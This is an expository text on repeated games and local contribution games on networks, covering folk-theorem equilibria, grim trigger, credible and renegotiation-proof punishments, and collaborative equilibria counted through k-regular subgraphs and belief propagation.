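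The effort game is an intermediate case because a specialist gets exactly her minmax payoff, the same as she would get with no neighbours, while the specialists' neighbours get more than theirs. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) draws on earlier work to show that patient players can reach every feasible payoff vector that gives each player strictly more than her worst single-round equilibrium payoff. Players can therefore threaten each deviator with a different equilibrium. In the linked pair with the square-root benefit, whoever deviates has to provide the whole unit of effort from then on and gets a payoff of 1.

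This threat can also keep two players in a bad arrangement. If each provides only 0.27 units, both get about 1.2, compared with 1.5 from sharing one unit equally in a single round. A player who raised her effort to 0.73 would get 1.27 in that round and 1 in every later one, so a patient player would not do it. Repetition can therefore leave both players worse off than they would be in a single-round equilibrium. This can't happen in the local contribution game, where the single-round equilibrium already gives everyone the lowest payoff possible in any equilibrium.

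### Two players with unequal shares

In the linked pair with a cost of 0.5 each, both players get 0.5 per round if they always contribute, which they can sustain only if δ is at least 0.5. If A instead contributes in every round while B contributes only in the 60% of rounds selected by a public random draw, A gets 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per round on average and B gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

B has a lot to lose and would conform at any δ above about 0.42. A saves 0.5 if she stops but loses only 0.1 in each later round, so she needs a δ of at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The table shows what happens as B does less.

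| B contributes | A's payoff | B's payoff | Lowest δ for the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.98 |

At 50%, A gets nothing from the relationship and would not keep contributing at a steady rate, however patient she is. Anything above 50% is possible if δ is high enough, and so is the reverse arrangement, in which A does less.

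In the rounds when B does not contribute, A gets −0.5, which is below her minmax payoff. She accepts this because her average payoff from then on is still positive if she continues. How patient she has to be depends on when these bad rounds occur. If the players have no public draw and follow a fixed five-round cycle in which B does not contribute in the second and fourth rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.90. This is because A is most tempted to stop in the first round of each cycle, when two of the next three rounds will be bad for her.

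Moving B's rest to the start of the relationship has the opposite effect. Suppose δ = 0.5, B contributes with probability 20% in round 0, and both players contribute in every later round. Discounted payoffs are again 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B, and both players are just willing to conform. The threshold of 0.83 therefore applies only to the steady 60% pattern, and less patient players can obtain the same payoffs if B's rest comes first.

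Public randomisation is convenient but unnecessary when players are sufficiently patient. Fudenberg and Maskin observe that players can approximate the intended payoffs without it by switching between actions in the right proportions. According to *Refundable Deposits*, a fixed sequence of actions can deliver the intended payoffs exactly while keeping continuation payoffs close to them at every point.

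### A star whose centre needs repaying

If the earlier star in which everyone's cost is 1.5 has four leaves, the total payoff is still highest when the centre contributes alone, because each leaf's contribution subtracts 0.5. The total is then 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Each leaf gets 1, but the centre gets −1.5, a loss she can avoid by defecting in every round.

The centre will keep contributing only if the leaves contribute too. If each leaf contributes in a fraction q of rounds, the centre gets 4q − 1.5 and each leaf gets 1 − 1.5q. The centre breaks even when q is 37.5%, where each leaf gets about 0.44 and the total payoff has fallen to 1.75.

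| Each leaf contributes | Centre's payoff | Each leaf's payoff | Total | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | impossible |
| 40% of the time | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.94 |
| 45% | 0.3 | 0.325 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.94 |
| Always | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | impossible |

Contributing costs each leaf 1.5, which is more than its degree of 1, so the leaves would never agree to contribute in every round. They will contribute in a fraction q of rounds, because the centre's contribution is worth 1 to each of them and they bear the cost of 1.5 only in those rounds. If q is above two thirds, they lose more than they gain. Cooperation on the star requires the least patience when q is about 45%, where the centre and the leaves gain almost equally.

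No equilibrium has a total above 1.75, however patient the players are. Each contribution by the centre adds 2.5 to the total, but the leaves together have to make 1.5 contributions to cover her cost, which lowers the total by 0.75. It falls because the leaves can compensate her only by contributing, and it costs a leaf 1.5 to give the centre 1. If the leaves could pay in money, 0.4 from each would more than cover the centre's cost, and the total would stay at 2.5.

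The leaves also need not contribute equally in return. Three could each contribute 55% of the time and the fourth never. The centre would then get 0.15, the three contributing leaves 0.175 each and the fourth leaf 1. With enough patience this is an equilibrium, and any of the four leaves could be the one that never contributes. Two contributing leaves would not be enough, since together they could contribute at most 1.33 per round before they would be better off without the arrangement.

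### Defection is still an equilibrium

Universal defection remains an equilibrium at every δ and on every network, because playing a single-round equilibrium after every history is always a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. Patience adds other equilibria without removing this one. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players always defect in equilibrium when δ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including one in which both always cooperate, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

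### Does the theorem predict anything?

Critics object that a theorem with so many equilibria makes no predictions. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls the folk theorem's lack of a mechanism for selecting a particular outcome a weak point. In the blog post *Economic game theory's "folk theorem" is not empirically relevant*, a researcher who studies how people learn in repeated games reports that colleagues greet surprising results with indifference because the folk theorem has taught them that strange things can happen in such games.

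The objection is right that the theorem does not single out an outcome, but it is easy to exaggerate how much the theorem permits. If we count all combinations of contribution frequencies equally, half of them give both players a positive payoff in the linked pair with a cost of 0.5, but only about 1.3% give everyone a positive payoff in the star with a cost of 1.5. The theorem implies that, without outside enforcement, a group in this star cannot sustain the arrangement with the highest total payoff, full contribution, or any arrangement in which fewer than three leaves help the centre.

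Binmore takes the theorem to show that self-interested people can cooperate without outside enforcement, provided they are patient, expect to keep meeting and can easily monitor one another. He adds that requiring efficiency would not determine which equilibrium they play, because there are usually many efficient ones. On the star, for example, the centre can always contribute while the leaves contribute 40%, 50% or 60% of the time. All three outcomes are efficient, because nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but the centre and the leaves prefer different rates.

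Players need information beyond the payoffs to select among the equilibria. Binmore thinks fairness evolved because groups needed some way to settle on an equilibrium, much as a country needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Gintis (2010) likens a social norm to a choreographer, since it acts as a shared signal from which each person learns what to do. The public draw in the example of unequal shares is a simple signal of this kind.

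Without a shared convention, players can fail to sustain cooperation even when all are willing to cooperate. Suppose A expects both players to contribute in every round, while B believes they have settled on the 60% arrangement. The first time B rests, A mistakes it for a defection and stops contributing for good, and B then stops too. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) argues more generally that mismatched expectations can easily lead players of repeated games to a disastrous outcome, and that conventions help by making their expectations consistent.

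A group's history can lead to a bad equilibrium as well as a good one. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, imagines two islands where people meet in pairs and can be friendly or aggressive. Both islands have the same payoff table, but on one everybody expects friendliness and gets 50, while on the other everybody expects aggression and gets 20. Someone who was friendly on the aggressive island would get 0. Myerson concludes that only a leader whom the islanders accept can change such expectations, and that the leader has to propose an equilibrium. On the star, a leader who urged the centre to contribute alone would fail, but one who proposed that the leaves help 45% of the time could succeed if δ was at least 0.83.

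It is less clear how much players can achieve by talking. In *Focal coordination and language in human evolution*, Myerson treats language as a way to coordinate and build trust, but notes that when a game has only one equilibrium, rational players must conform to it whatever they say. So talk could not produce contributions in a single round of the local contribution game, though it might direct players to a better equilibrium in the repeated game. But Binmore points out that each player may want the other to cooperate whatever she herself intends to do, so her promise reveals nothing about her plans.

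The linked pair has this problem. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each player chooses between grim trigger and always defecting. If both use grim trigger, each gets 0.5. If only one does, she gets −0.1 and the other gets 0.2. If neither does, both get 0. A player who plans to defect gets 0.2 instead of 0 if the other uses grim trigger, so she has a reason to promise cooperation.

More patient players need less trust in each other. In this comparison, a player should choose grim trigger if she thinks the other will use it with a probability of at least (1 − δ)/δ. That probability is 100% at the threshold δ of 0.5, 25% when δ is 0.8, and 11% when δ is 0.9. When δ is high, a slightly persuasive promise or a modest record of cooperation could therefore be enough to start contributions.

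*Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, a reply to Binmore, raises a different objection, that folk-theorem equilibria with several players lack dynamic stability, so a group might not stay at one even if a norm had led it there. It attributes sustained cooperation to an evolved emotional attachment to reciprocity and to one's own group. Grim trigger is vulnerable to this criticism because a single mistaken defection ends all contributions for good. The theorem guarantees only that no player gains by deviating alone, not that the group would recover from a mistake.

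## When a threat to stop contributing is credible

Grim trigger deters a player from defecting only if she believes that her neighbours will stop contributing. Stopping hurts them too, because they lose whatever they were getting from one another. Dall'Asta and colleagues argue that many threats on a network are therefore not credible. In their account, a player can credibly threaten only some of her neighbours, and they must threaten her in return.

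### Three players in a triangle

Suppose three players are all linked to one another, each has a contribution cost of 0.5, and all of them use grim trigger. Each gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per round. If player 3 defects and the others carry out their threat, everyone gets 0 from then on. But if players 1 and 2 keep contributing, each still gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per round, which is better than 0. Dall'Asta and colleagues conclude that player 3 should not believe the threat, so she defects and gets 2 per round without contributing.

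The argument works for any cost below 1, because one contributing neighbour then covers the cost. If the cost is between 1 and 2, a player needs both neighbours to contribute. At a cost of 1.5, full contribution gives each player 0.5. If player 3 defects, players 1 and 2 would each get −0.5 by continuing, so they stop. Player 3 foresees this and contributes. The higher cost makes it possible for all three to contribute, but their total payoff is 1.5, compared with 3 when the cost is 0.5 and two players contribute while the third free-rides.

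Threats also have to be mutual. Suppose the cost is 0.5 again and the players watch one another in a circle: player 1 stops if player 2 defects, player 2 stops if player 3 defects, and player 3 stops if player 1 defects. If player 3 defects, player 2 is supposed to stop, but player 1 would then stop too, leaving player 2 with 0. If player 2 keeps contributing, so does player 1, who watches only player 2, and player 2 gets 0.5. Player 2 therefore has no reason to punish player 3.

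### The collaborative equilibrium

Two neighbours are conditional partners if each contributes only as long as the other does. Let γ_i be the number of player i's conditional partners, and let c_i be the number of her neighbours who contribute, partners or not. In a collaborative equilibrium, some players contribute and the rest always defect. Contributors watch only their conditional partners, and every contributor i satisfies

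X_i ≤ γ_i < X_i + 1.

For example, a contributor with a cost of 1.5 has exactly two conditional partners, no matter how many neighbours she has. The players who always defect are also playing a best reply, because nobody's contribution depends on theirs.

The proof assumes that players are very patient and care only about their long-run payoffs. It also assumes that each player considers how her own partners would react to her, but not how defections might spread further through the network.

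- **Enough partners.** Player i gets c_i − X_i per round if she contributes. If she defects, her γ_i partners stop and she gets c_i − γ_i. She contributes if γ_i is at least X_i.
- **Mutual watching.** Suppose a neighbour j, who does not watch player i, defects. Player i now has c_i − 1 contributing neighbours, but as many players watch her as before. She gets c_i − 1 − X_i if she continues and c_i − 1 − γ_i if she stops. Since γ_i is at least X_i, she has no reason to stop, so a threat against j would be empty.
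- **No spare partners.** Suppose instead that j is one of her partners. After j defects, she has γ_i − 1 partners left. She still gets c_i − 1 − X_i if she continues, but she now gets c_i − 1 − (γ_i − 1) = c_i − γ_i if she stops. Stopping is better only if γ_i is below X_i + 1.

Suppose a player has four contributing neighbours and a contribution cost of 1.5. If she has one partner, she gets 2.5 by contributing and 3 by defecting, so she defects. If she has three partners, she gets 2.5 by contributing and only 1 by defecting, so she contributes. But if one of the three stops, she gets 1.5 by continuing and 1 by stopping, so she continues, and each of the three can defect without losing her contribution. If she has two partners and one of them stops, she gets 1.5 by continuing and 2 by stopping, so her threat to stop is credible.

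Under grim trigger, when all players observed each other, each additional contributing neighbour made full contribution easier to sustain. Here an additional partner can make the arrangement unsustainable, because a player who can do without one partner will not punish a partner for failing to contribute. The network determines which groups of contributors can satisfy the condition for all members at once.

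### Impatience acts like a higher cost

The same payoffs give a condition for any discount factor. A player who defects keeps all c_i contributions for one round, before her partners stop. Her average payoff is therefore (1 − δ)c_i + δ(c_i − γ_i), or c_i − δγ_i. Contributing gives her c_i − X_i, so she contributes if

δγ_i ≥ X_i.

If a partner has just stopped, c_i − 1 neighbours still contribute, and γ_i − 1 of them are partners. Continuing gives her c_i − 1 − X_i, and stopping gives her c_i − 1 − δ(γ_i − 1). Her threat is credible if

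δ(γ_i − 1) ≤ X_i.

The two conditions together require γ_i to lie between X_i/δ and X_i/δ + 1. An impatient player therefore needs as many partners as a very patient player whose cost is X_i/δ. For example, a player whose cost is 1.9 needs two partners when δ is close to 1, but three when δ = 0.9, because X_i/δ is then about 2.11. Two partners would no longer keep her contributing, because their future contributions are worth only 1.8 to her now, less than her cost of 1.9.

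| Conditional partners at a cost of 1.9 | Range of δ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.63 to 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.38 to 0.48 |

Each row has both a lower and an upper limit on δ, because more patient players are more willing to contribute but less willing to punish. A player with three partners contributes at any δ above 0.63, but once δ exceeds 0.95, she values the two remaining relationships too much to give them up when the third partner defects.

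The finite-δ condition also settles the case where the cost is a whole number. At a cost of 2, the original inequality gives a player two partners, but she is then indifferent between contributing and defecting only in the limit as δ approaches 1, and she defects at any lower δ. She therefore needs three partners, which also makes her threat credible because 2δ is less than 2.

### A well-connected player who will not punish

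The conditions are most convincing on a tree, a network without loops, when each player sees only her neighbours' actions. In a star with four leaves where everyone's cost is 0.5, grim trigger sustains full contribution at any δ of at least 0.5 if all players see everyone's actions. If each leaf sees only the centre and one leaf defects, the other three do not know, and they continue contributing as long as the centre does.

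At δ = 0.8, the centre gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 per round if she ignores the defection. If she punishes it, she gets 3 in that round and nothing afterwards, for an average of 0.6. She cannot withhold her contribution from the defector alone, so punishing would also lose her the contributions of her three cooperating neighbours. The leaf can predict that the centre will keep contributing, so the leaf defects and gets 1 per round instead of 0.5.

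Grim trigger is still a Nash equilibrium on this star. A leaf contributes if she believes that the centre will stop contributing once she defects, so the centre never has to carry out the threat. But grim trigger is not a sequential equilibrium, the counterpart of subgame perfection for players who have seen different things, because carrying out the threat is not the centre's best reply once a leaf has defected. The centre would punish a single leaf only if δ were at most 1/6, but the leaves contribute only if δ is at least 0.5.

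A higher cost for the centre changes this. If her cost is 3.5 and the leaves' remain at 0.5, losing one of the four leaves would leave her with 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 per round, so she would stop contributing. Full contribution is then credible at any δ of at least 0.875. If her cost is 2.5 and the players are very patient, she has three conditional partners, and the fourth leaf free-rides. A player with many neighbours and a low cost is therefore a weak enforcer, although she has the most to lose if everyone stops contributing. Strategies more elaborate than grim trigger can overcome her reluctance to stop, and they belong with the analysis of local monitoring.

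### What subgame perfection allows

In the triangle, by contrast, all three players are neighbours, so everyone sees every defection. Permanent mutual defection is therefore subgame perfect, as in Friedman's theorem, and so is grim trigger, which threatens it. At a cost of 0.5, grim trigger sustains full contribution by all three players whenever δ is at least 0.25.

After player 3 defects, players 1 and 2 would each be better off if both kept contributing than if both stopped, but neither would gain by contributing alone. Dall'Asta and colleagues call the threat in the triangle "not credible" because they compare both players stopping with both continuing. Their test is stricter than subgame perfection, which requires only that no player could gain by changing her own behaviour alone.

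The stricter test resembles renegotiation-proofness, which requires that players not want to agree to replace a punishment when the time comes to carry it out. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) argued for this requirement in two-player games. If one player cheats, the other can propose that they overlook it and continue cooperating. Farrell and Maskin find it inconsistent to assume that players can agree on a good equilibrium at the start but not after a defection.

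Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for every player than another. A continuation is the play that the equilibrium prescribes after some history. According to Farrell and Maskin, the definition coincides with one that Bernheim and Ray (1989) developed independently in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. The requirement is modest in one respect, since an equilibrium in which everyone always defects satisfies it. That equilibrium has only one continuation, so players have no better one to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also compares each continuation with other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibria.

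If applied consistently, renegotiation-proofness also rules out the threats that Dall'Asta and colleagues accept. In a linked pair with a cost of 0.5, grim trigger leaves both players with 0 after a defection, when both could return to 0.5. In the triangle with a cost of 1.5, all three players get 0 when each could get 0.5. Both cases are collaborative equilibria, yet all the players would gain by forgiving the defector.

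Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, distinguish two odd features of punishments that spread through a community. Innocent players stop cooperating with one another, and an innocent player and a guilty one refuse to resume cooperation that would benefit both. The test in the triangle rules out only the first, because it allows players 1 and 2 to keep cooperating without player 3 but does not allow all three to start again together. Credibility as Dall'Asta and colleagues define it thus lies between subgame perfection and renegotiation-proofness.

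One argument for keeping permanent punishments is that a defection may destroy the trust that a new agreement would need. Another is that players can exploit forgiveness. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Geir Asheim in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original social norm. A player could then accept an offer to resume cooperation, cheat, and invoke the norm to avoid punishment. The other player foresees this and does not make the offer.

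### Punishments that someone wants to carry out

Cooperation can survive renegotiation if the innocent player benefits from the punishment. In the linked pair with a cost of 0.5, suppose that after A defects, she has to contribute alone for one round before both contribute again. B gets 1 in that round instead of her usual 0.5, so she does not want to renegotiate.

A gains 0.5 by defecting and gets −0.5 instead of 0.5 one round later, so she conforms if δ is at least 0.5. If she refuses to make amends, she again gains 0.5, but the punishment starts over, which lowers her payoff in the following round by 1. The threshold is therefore the same, as it is for grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) with the general result that forgiveness after such a penance sustains cooperation at every δ at which any Nash equilibrium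 can. They note that this is unusual, since the prospect of renegotiation limits cooperation in many other games. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general sufficient conditions and repairs it by making the conditions slightly more demanding. The calculation for the linked pair does not depend on that proof.

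Ali and colleagues extend penance to communities of many players. In their model, pairs of players meet at random times, and each player chooses a separate level of effort for each partner. After a defection, the guilty player does a favour for the next partner she meets and receives nothing in return, while all the innocent pairs continue as before. If everyone sees every interaction, being able to renegotiate does not reduce how much cooperation the community can sustain. Ali and colleagues attribute earlier, more pessimistic results partly to the assumption that both partners behave alike during a punishment.

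This solution does not carry over directly to the local contribution game, because a player there cannot treat one neighbour differently from another. When everyone normally contributes, a defector has nothing extra to offer, and the others can hurt her only by withholding contributions that innocent players also want. Suppose players 1 and 2 in the triangle want to punish player 3, and player 1 withholds her contribution for one round. She saves X, but player 2 loses 1. Together, the two innocent players gain only if X is above 1, which is also the cost above which Dall'Asta and colleagues consider the threat credible.

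Even below that cost, one of the innocent players gains, which is enough for weak renegotiation-proofness. Suppose the cost is 0.5, and player 1 stops contributing for one round after player 3 defects, player 2 after player 1 defects, and player 3 after player 2 defects. If player 3 defects, player 1 gets 2 in the next round, and players 2 and 3 get 0.5 each instead of 1.5. Then everyone contributes again. A defector saves 0.5 and loses 1 a round later, so she conforms if δ is at least 0.5. Player 2 has the same incentive to keep contributing during the punishment, because she would be punished next if she defected. The players cannot agree unanimously to skip the punishment, because it gives player 1 the highest payoff available to anyone in the triangle.

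With this scheme, all three players contribute at a cost of 0.5, although no collaborative equilibrium on the triangle has three contributors at that cost. The result of Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore depends on their restriction to strategies that stop permanently, not only on requiring threats to be credible. The scheme's weaknesses are that everyone must know who defected and whose turn it is to rest, and that player 2 loses when somebody else defects. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their definition is adequate for three or more players, because a smaller group might renegotiate on its own. In this example, players 2 and 3 would like player 1 to contribute, but she would lose by agreeing.

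Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, found that renegotiation restricts which networks can sustain favours between pairs of people. In their model, any two people interact too rarely to sustain an exchange without outside pressure. For the exchange to be renegotiation-proof and locally enforceable, every two people who do each other favours must have a friend in common. Miller and Tan (2021), in *Seeking Relationship Support*, obtain high cooperation on such links by having guilty players make restitution instead of excluding them.

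### Defections that spread

The proof of the collaborative equilibrium assumed that players ignore indirect effects. In the triangle, that assumption offers another way to reach the paper's conclusion. Suppose the cost is 0.5, each player watches both others, and player 3 defects. If player 1 considers only the direct loss of player 3's contribution, she expects player 2 to keep contributing, so she does too. But if she realises that player 2 is also about to stop, she stops as well.

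Dall'Asta and colleagues call players who overlook such effects nearsighted. They interpret the assumption as a lack of information, meaning that a player knows only her neighbours and how many others each of them interacts with. The assumption is harmless on a tree, because a defection by one neighbour can affect player i's other neighbours only through her own behaviour, so she has no other effects to foresee. If the network has loops, the defection can also affect them by another route.

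Foresight does not weaken the incentive to contribute, because a player loses more by defecting if this leads other neighbours to stop as well as her partners. But according to Dall'Asta and colleagues, the argument that watching must be mutual fails. For example, in a triangle where player 2 has a cost of 1.5 and the others have costs of 0.5, player 2 is a conditional partner of both players 1 and 3, who are not partners of each other. If player 3 defects, player 2 will stop, because one contributing neighbour is not enough for her. A farsighted player 1 sees the defection, knows that her only partner is about to stop, and stops immediately, since another contribution would cost her 0.5 and bring her nothing in return. Player 1 therefore reacts to player 3, even though player 3 does not react to her.

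In that case the three players still contribute as long as nobody defects. In other cases, the arrangement can fail entirely because players look ahead. In presentation slides from 2012, Dall'Asta and colleagues give an example with five players whose partnerships form a chain, 4–2–1–3–5. Two triangles, 1–2–4 and 1–3–5, that share player 1 form one network that fits this example. If players 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 1.5 and players 4 and 5 have costs of 0.5, everyone has the right number of partners.

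If player 2 defects, player 4 stops as well. A nearsighted player 1 overlooks this. She counts three remaining contributors, of whom only player 3 is her partner, and compares 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 from continuing with 2 from stopping. She stops, as the equilibrium requires. A farsighted player 1 knows that player 4 will leave whatever she does, and that if she stops, player 3 will stop and then player 5. She compares 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 from continuing with 0 from stopping, and continues. Player 2 can therefore defect without losing player 1's contribution. She gets 1 per round instead of 0.5, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium for players who look ahead.

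The problem arises because player 1 connects two otherwise separate groups and can abandon one to save the other. The slides therefore add a sufficient condition for avoiding it: removing any one contributor must not split the remaining partners in her group into separate parts. Pairs, loops and complete networks (where everyone is linked to everyone) avoid the problem, as do trees, where the indirect effects do not arise. Dall'Asta and colleagues think the equilibria probably also survive on random and dense networks, but they do not prove it.

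*Close-knit Neighborhoods* (Polanski 2023) studies farsighted players. In its game, a contributor also benefits from her own contribution, but by less than it costs her. If we subtract this benefit from the cost, the paper's main example becomes a local contribution game with a cost between 1 and 2. The example has six players in two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, with further links between 2 and 5 and between 3 and 4. Players can change their actions one at a time, in public and in any order, and they care only about where the process ends.

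Suppose all six players contribute and player 1 considers defecting. She may fear that players 2 and 3 will stop too, while the other triangle keeps contributing. She would then lose both their contributions, so she does not defect. But she may instead hope that only player 6 will follow her. Players 2, 3, 4 and 5 form a loop in which each still has two contributing neighbours, so they could continue without players 1 and 6. Player 1 would then still receive contributions from players 2 and 3 without contributing herself.

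Both sequences are consistent with farsighted behaviour. Polanski finds that full contribution is stable in this network if players expect the worst outcome that could follow from their own defection, but not if they expect the best. Trigger strategies remove this ambiguity by specifying in advance who watches whom. Without a shared understanding of this, player 1 cannot tell from the network and the costs alone whether her neighbours would stop contributing.

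## Which groups of contributors can hold together

In a collaborative equilibrium, each contributor i has γ_i conditional partners, just enough to make contributing worthwhile. Keeping only the links between partners leaves a subgraph, a selection of the network's players and links. Dall'Asta and colleagues show that every collaborative equilibrium corresponds to a subgraph in which each contributor i has exactly γ_i links. Conversely, every such subgraph supports an equilibrium among nearsighted players. Finding equilibria therefore means looking for these subgraphs in the network.

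When everyone has the same cost X, every contributor needs the same number of partners, γ, which is X rounded up. If X is below 1, each contributor has one partner, so the contributors form separate pairs. If X is between 1 and 2, each has two partners, so they form separate closed loops. If X is between 2 and 3, each has three partners, and the smallest possible group is four players who are all linked to one another. The erased links still carry benefits between neighbours, but nobody's contribution depends on them.

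### Four players, all linked

Four players who are all neighbours have six links between them, few enough to list every equilibrium by hand.

With γ = 1, either one pair contributes while the other two players defect, or all four players contribute in two pairs. There are six equilibria of the first kind, one for each link, and three of the second, one for each way to split four players into two pairs. On average across these nine equilibria, 67% of players contribute.

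With γ = 2, three players can form a triangle while the fourth defects. There are four such equilibria, one for each possible defector. All four players can also form a loop, which gives three more equilibria, one for each player who could be the only one not partnered with player 1. On average across the seven equilibria, 86% of players contribute. With γ = 3, each contributor needs all three of the others, so everyone contributes.

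| Cost | γ | Equilibria with contributions | Average share contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 9 (6 single pairs, 3 double pairs) | 67% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 2 | 7 (4 triangles, 3 loops of four) | 86% |
| Between 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 (everyone) | 100% |

Universal defection is also an equilibrium at every cost. All 17 equilibria in the table also hold for players who look ahead, because removing one contributor never splits the rest of her group.

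The count treats two equilibria as different if the same people contribute but have different partners. For example, it counts the three double pairs separately, though they look identical to an observer who sees only contributions. Counting only distinct sets of contributors gives seven, five and one, with average shares of 57%, 80% and 100%, so the pattern is the same.

As in the triangle, having more contributors does not necessarily make the group better off. At costs of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the total payoff averages about 6.7, 5.1 and 2 across the equilibria in the corresponding rows.

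### Why a higher cost requires larger groups

Among equilibria in which somebody contributes, contributions are more widespread when their cost is higher. A higher cost makes defecting more tempting, so a contributor needs more partners who would stop if she did. A group in which everyone has γ partners has at least γ + 1 members. When the cost is low, small groups can sustain contributions, and each can form independently of the others. This allows many equilibria, most of them with some defectors. When the cost is high, only large groups can sustain contributions, and there are fewer ways to arrange them. Because the comparison excludes equilibria in which nobody contributes, it does not imply that raising the cost would lead more people to contribute.

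A simple procedure identifies players who cannot contribute in any of these equilibria. It removes everyone with fewer than γ neighbours, then everyone who now has fewer than γ neighbours left, and so on until every remaining player has at least γ remaining neighbours. Graph theorists call the remaining network the γ-core. On a star where everyone's cost is 1.5, the leaves go first and then the centre, so no collaborative equilibrium has any contributors. The part-time arrangements that patient players can sustain on a star with four leaves do not count as collaborative equilibria.

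When γ is 3 or more, belonging to the core does not guarantee that a player can contribute. Suppose four players form a ring, a fifth is linked to all of them, and everyone's cost is 2.5. Each ring player has three neighbours and the fifth player has four, so all five are in the core. But a ring player can contribute only if all three of her neighbours are partners, so if one ring player contributes, they all do. The fifth player then has four partners, one more than she needs, so she would not punish a single defector, and no group of contributors can hold together.

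### Counting equilibria on large random networks

Nobody can list the equilibria of a network with thousands of players, but it is possible to estimate how many there are. Dall'Asta and colleagues mainly study random regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours and the links are otherwise random. They write ρ for the share of players who contribute and define

s(ρ) = (1/N) log(number of equilibria with share ρ),

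in the limit of a large number of players N. They call s(ρ) the entropy, a term from physics. The number of equilibria is then roughly e^(s(ρ)N). With 100 players and s(ρ) = 0.1, for example, there are about e^10, or 22,000. If s(ρ) is negative, a large network typically has none.

To estimate s(ρ), they use belief propagation, a method that replaces one large counting problem with many small ones. Pretti and Weigt had already applied it to subgraphs of this kind in *Sudden emergence of q-regular subgraphs in random graphs*. For each player i and each neighbour j, the method estimates the probability that i needs j as a partner, using only i's other neighbours. It starts with guesses and updates them repeatedly. If exactly γ − 1 of the other neighbours need player i, she needs j to complete her set. If γ of them do, she has enough partners without j. If none do, she defects. No other number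 is compatible with an equilibrium, so the method excludes those cases. After many rounds, the probabilities usually settle and are then used to calculate the chance that each player contributes and the number of equilibria.

The case of γ = 2 on a network where everyone has four neighbours can be solved by hand. Let y be the odds that a neighbour needs player i, which are the same on every link. Among three of her neighbours, the relative weights for none, one or two needing her are 1, 3y and 3y². She needs the fourth neighbour only if exactly one of the three needs her, so the odds that she does are 3y/(1 + 3y²). These odds must also equal y, which gives y² = 2/3. Across all four neighbours, the weight for exactly two needing her is 6y² = 4, against 1 for none. She therefore contributes in four fifths of all equilibria.

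The same equations give the results below for other values of γ. The typical share is the ρ that maximizes s(ρ). In a large network, almost all equilibria have a share close to it, because even a slightly lower s(ρ) means exponentially fewer equilibria.

| Partners needed (γ), degree 4 | Typical share contributing | Highest s(ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.32 |

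As with four players, a higher cost goes with fewer equilibria and more contributors. The number of equilibria is still very large in every row. With 100 players, this number has about 29 digits for γ = 1 and 14 for γ = 3.

### A critical mass of contributors

Dall'Asta and colleagues also study atypical equilibria by giving extra weight to those with more or fewer contributors and solving the equations again. For γ = 1 and γ = 2, they find equilibria at every share of contributors between 0 and 1, since players can add or remove one pair or loop at a time. For γ = 3 on networks of degree 4, they report that every equilibrium except universal defection has a share of at least about 0.8. They compare this to the sociological theory of critical mass, in which collective action succeeds only if enough people take part at once. In their model, the minimum follows from the payoffs and the network,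 and they don't need to assume that individuals wait for a certain level of participation.

Groups of contributors have a minimum size because random networks contain very few small, dense groups. Near any one player, a large random network looks like a tree, and a finite tree has ends where players have only one neighbour. A group in which everyone has three partners cannot have such ends, so it must extend until its branches meet.

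The existence of a minimum is more certain than its exact value of 0.8. One can calculate the average number of groups in which each member has three partners in a random network of degree 4. For groups with less than about 39% of the players, this average shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so there is certainly a critical mass. For groups with 50%, the average grows exponentially. This does not prove that a typical network has groups of that size, because a few unusual networks could account for the high average. But the belief-propagation equations also have a stable solution with a positive s(ρ) at a share of two thirds, which suggests that the true minimum is below 0.8.

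The minimum also depends on the network. Dall'Asta and colleagues report in their 2012 slides that it falls as everyone's degree rises. Pretti and Weigt studied Erdős–Rényi networks, in which every pair of players is linked with the same probability, so some players have many more neighbours than others. They found that large groups in which each member has three partners appear abruptly when the average degree reaches about 3.35, and that the first such groups include about 24% of all players. At a cost of 2.5, a few extra links can therefore allow about a quarter of the population to sustain contributions when no sizeable group could do so before.

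Mathematicians have since proved parts of this picture. *The first k-regular subgraph is large* (Gao, 2013) shows that when links are added at random, the first group with γ partners each is never a vanishingly small part of the γ-core, for any γ of at least 3. For large γ, it includes nearly the whole core. *k-regular subgraphs near the k-core threshold of a random graph* (Mitsche, Molloy and Prałat, 2018) proves that for large γ, such groups exist once the average degree is very slightly above the level where the core appears.

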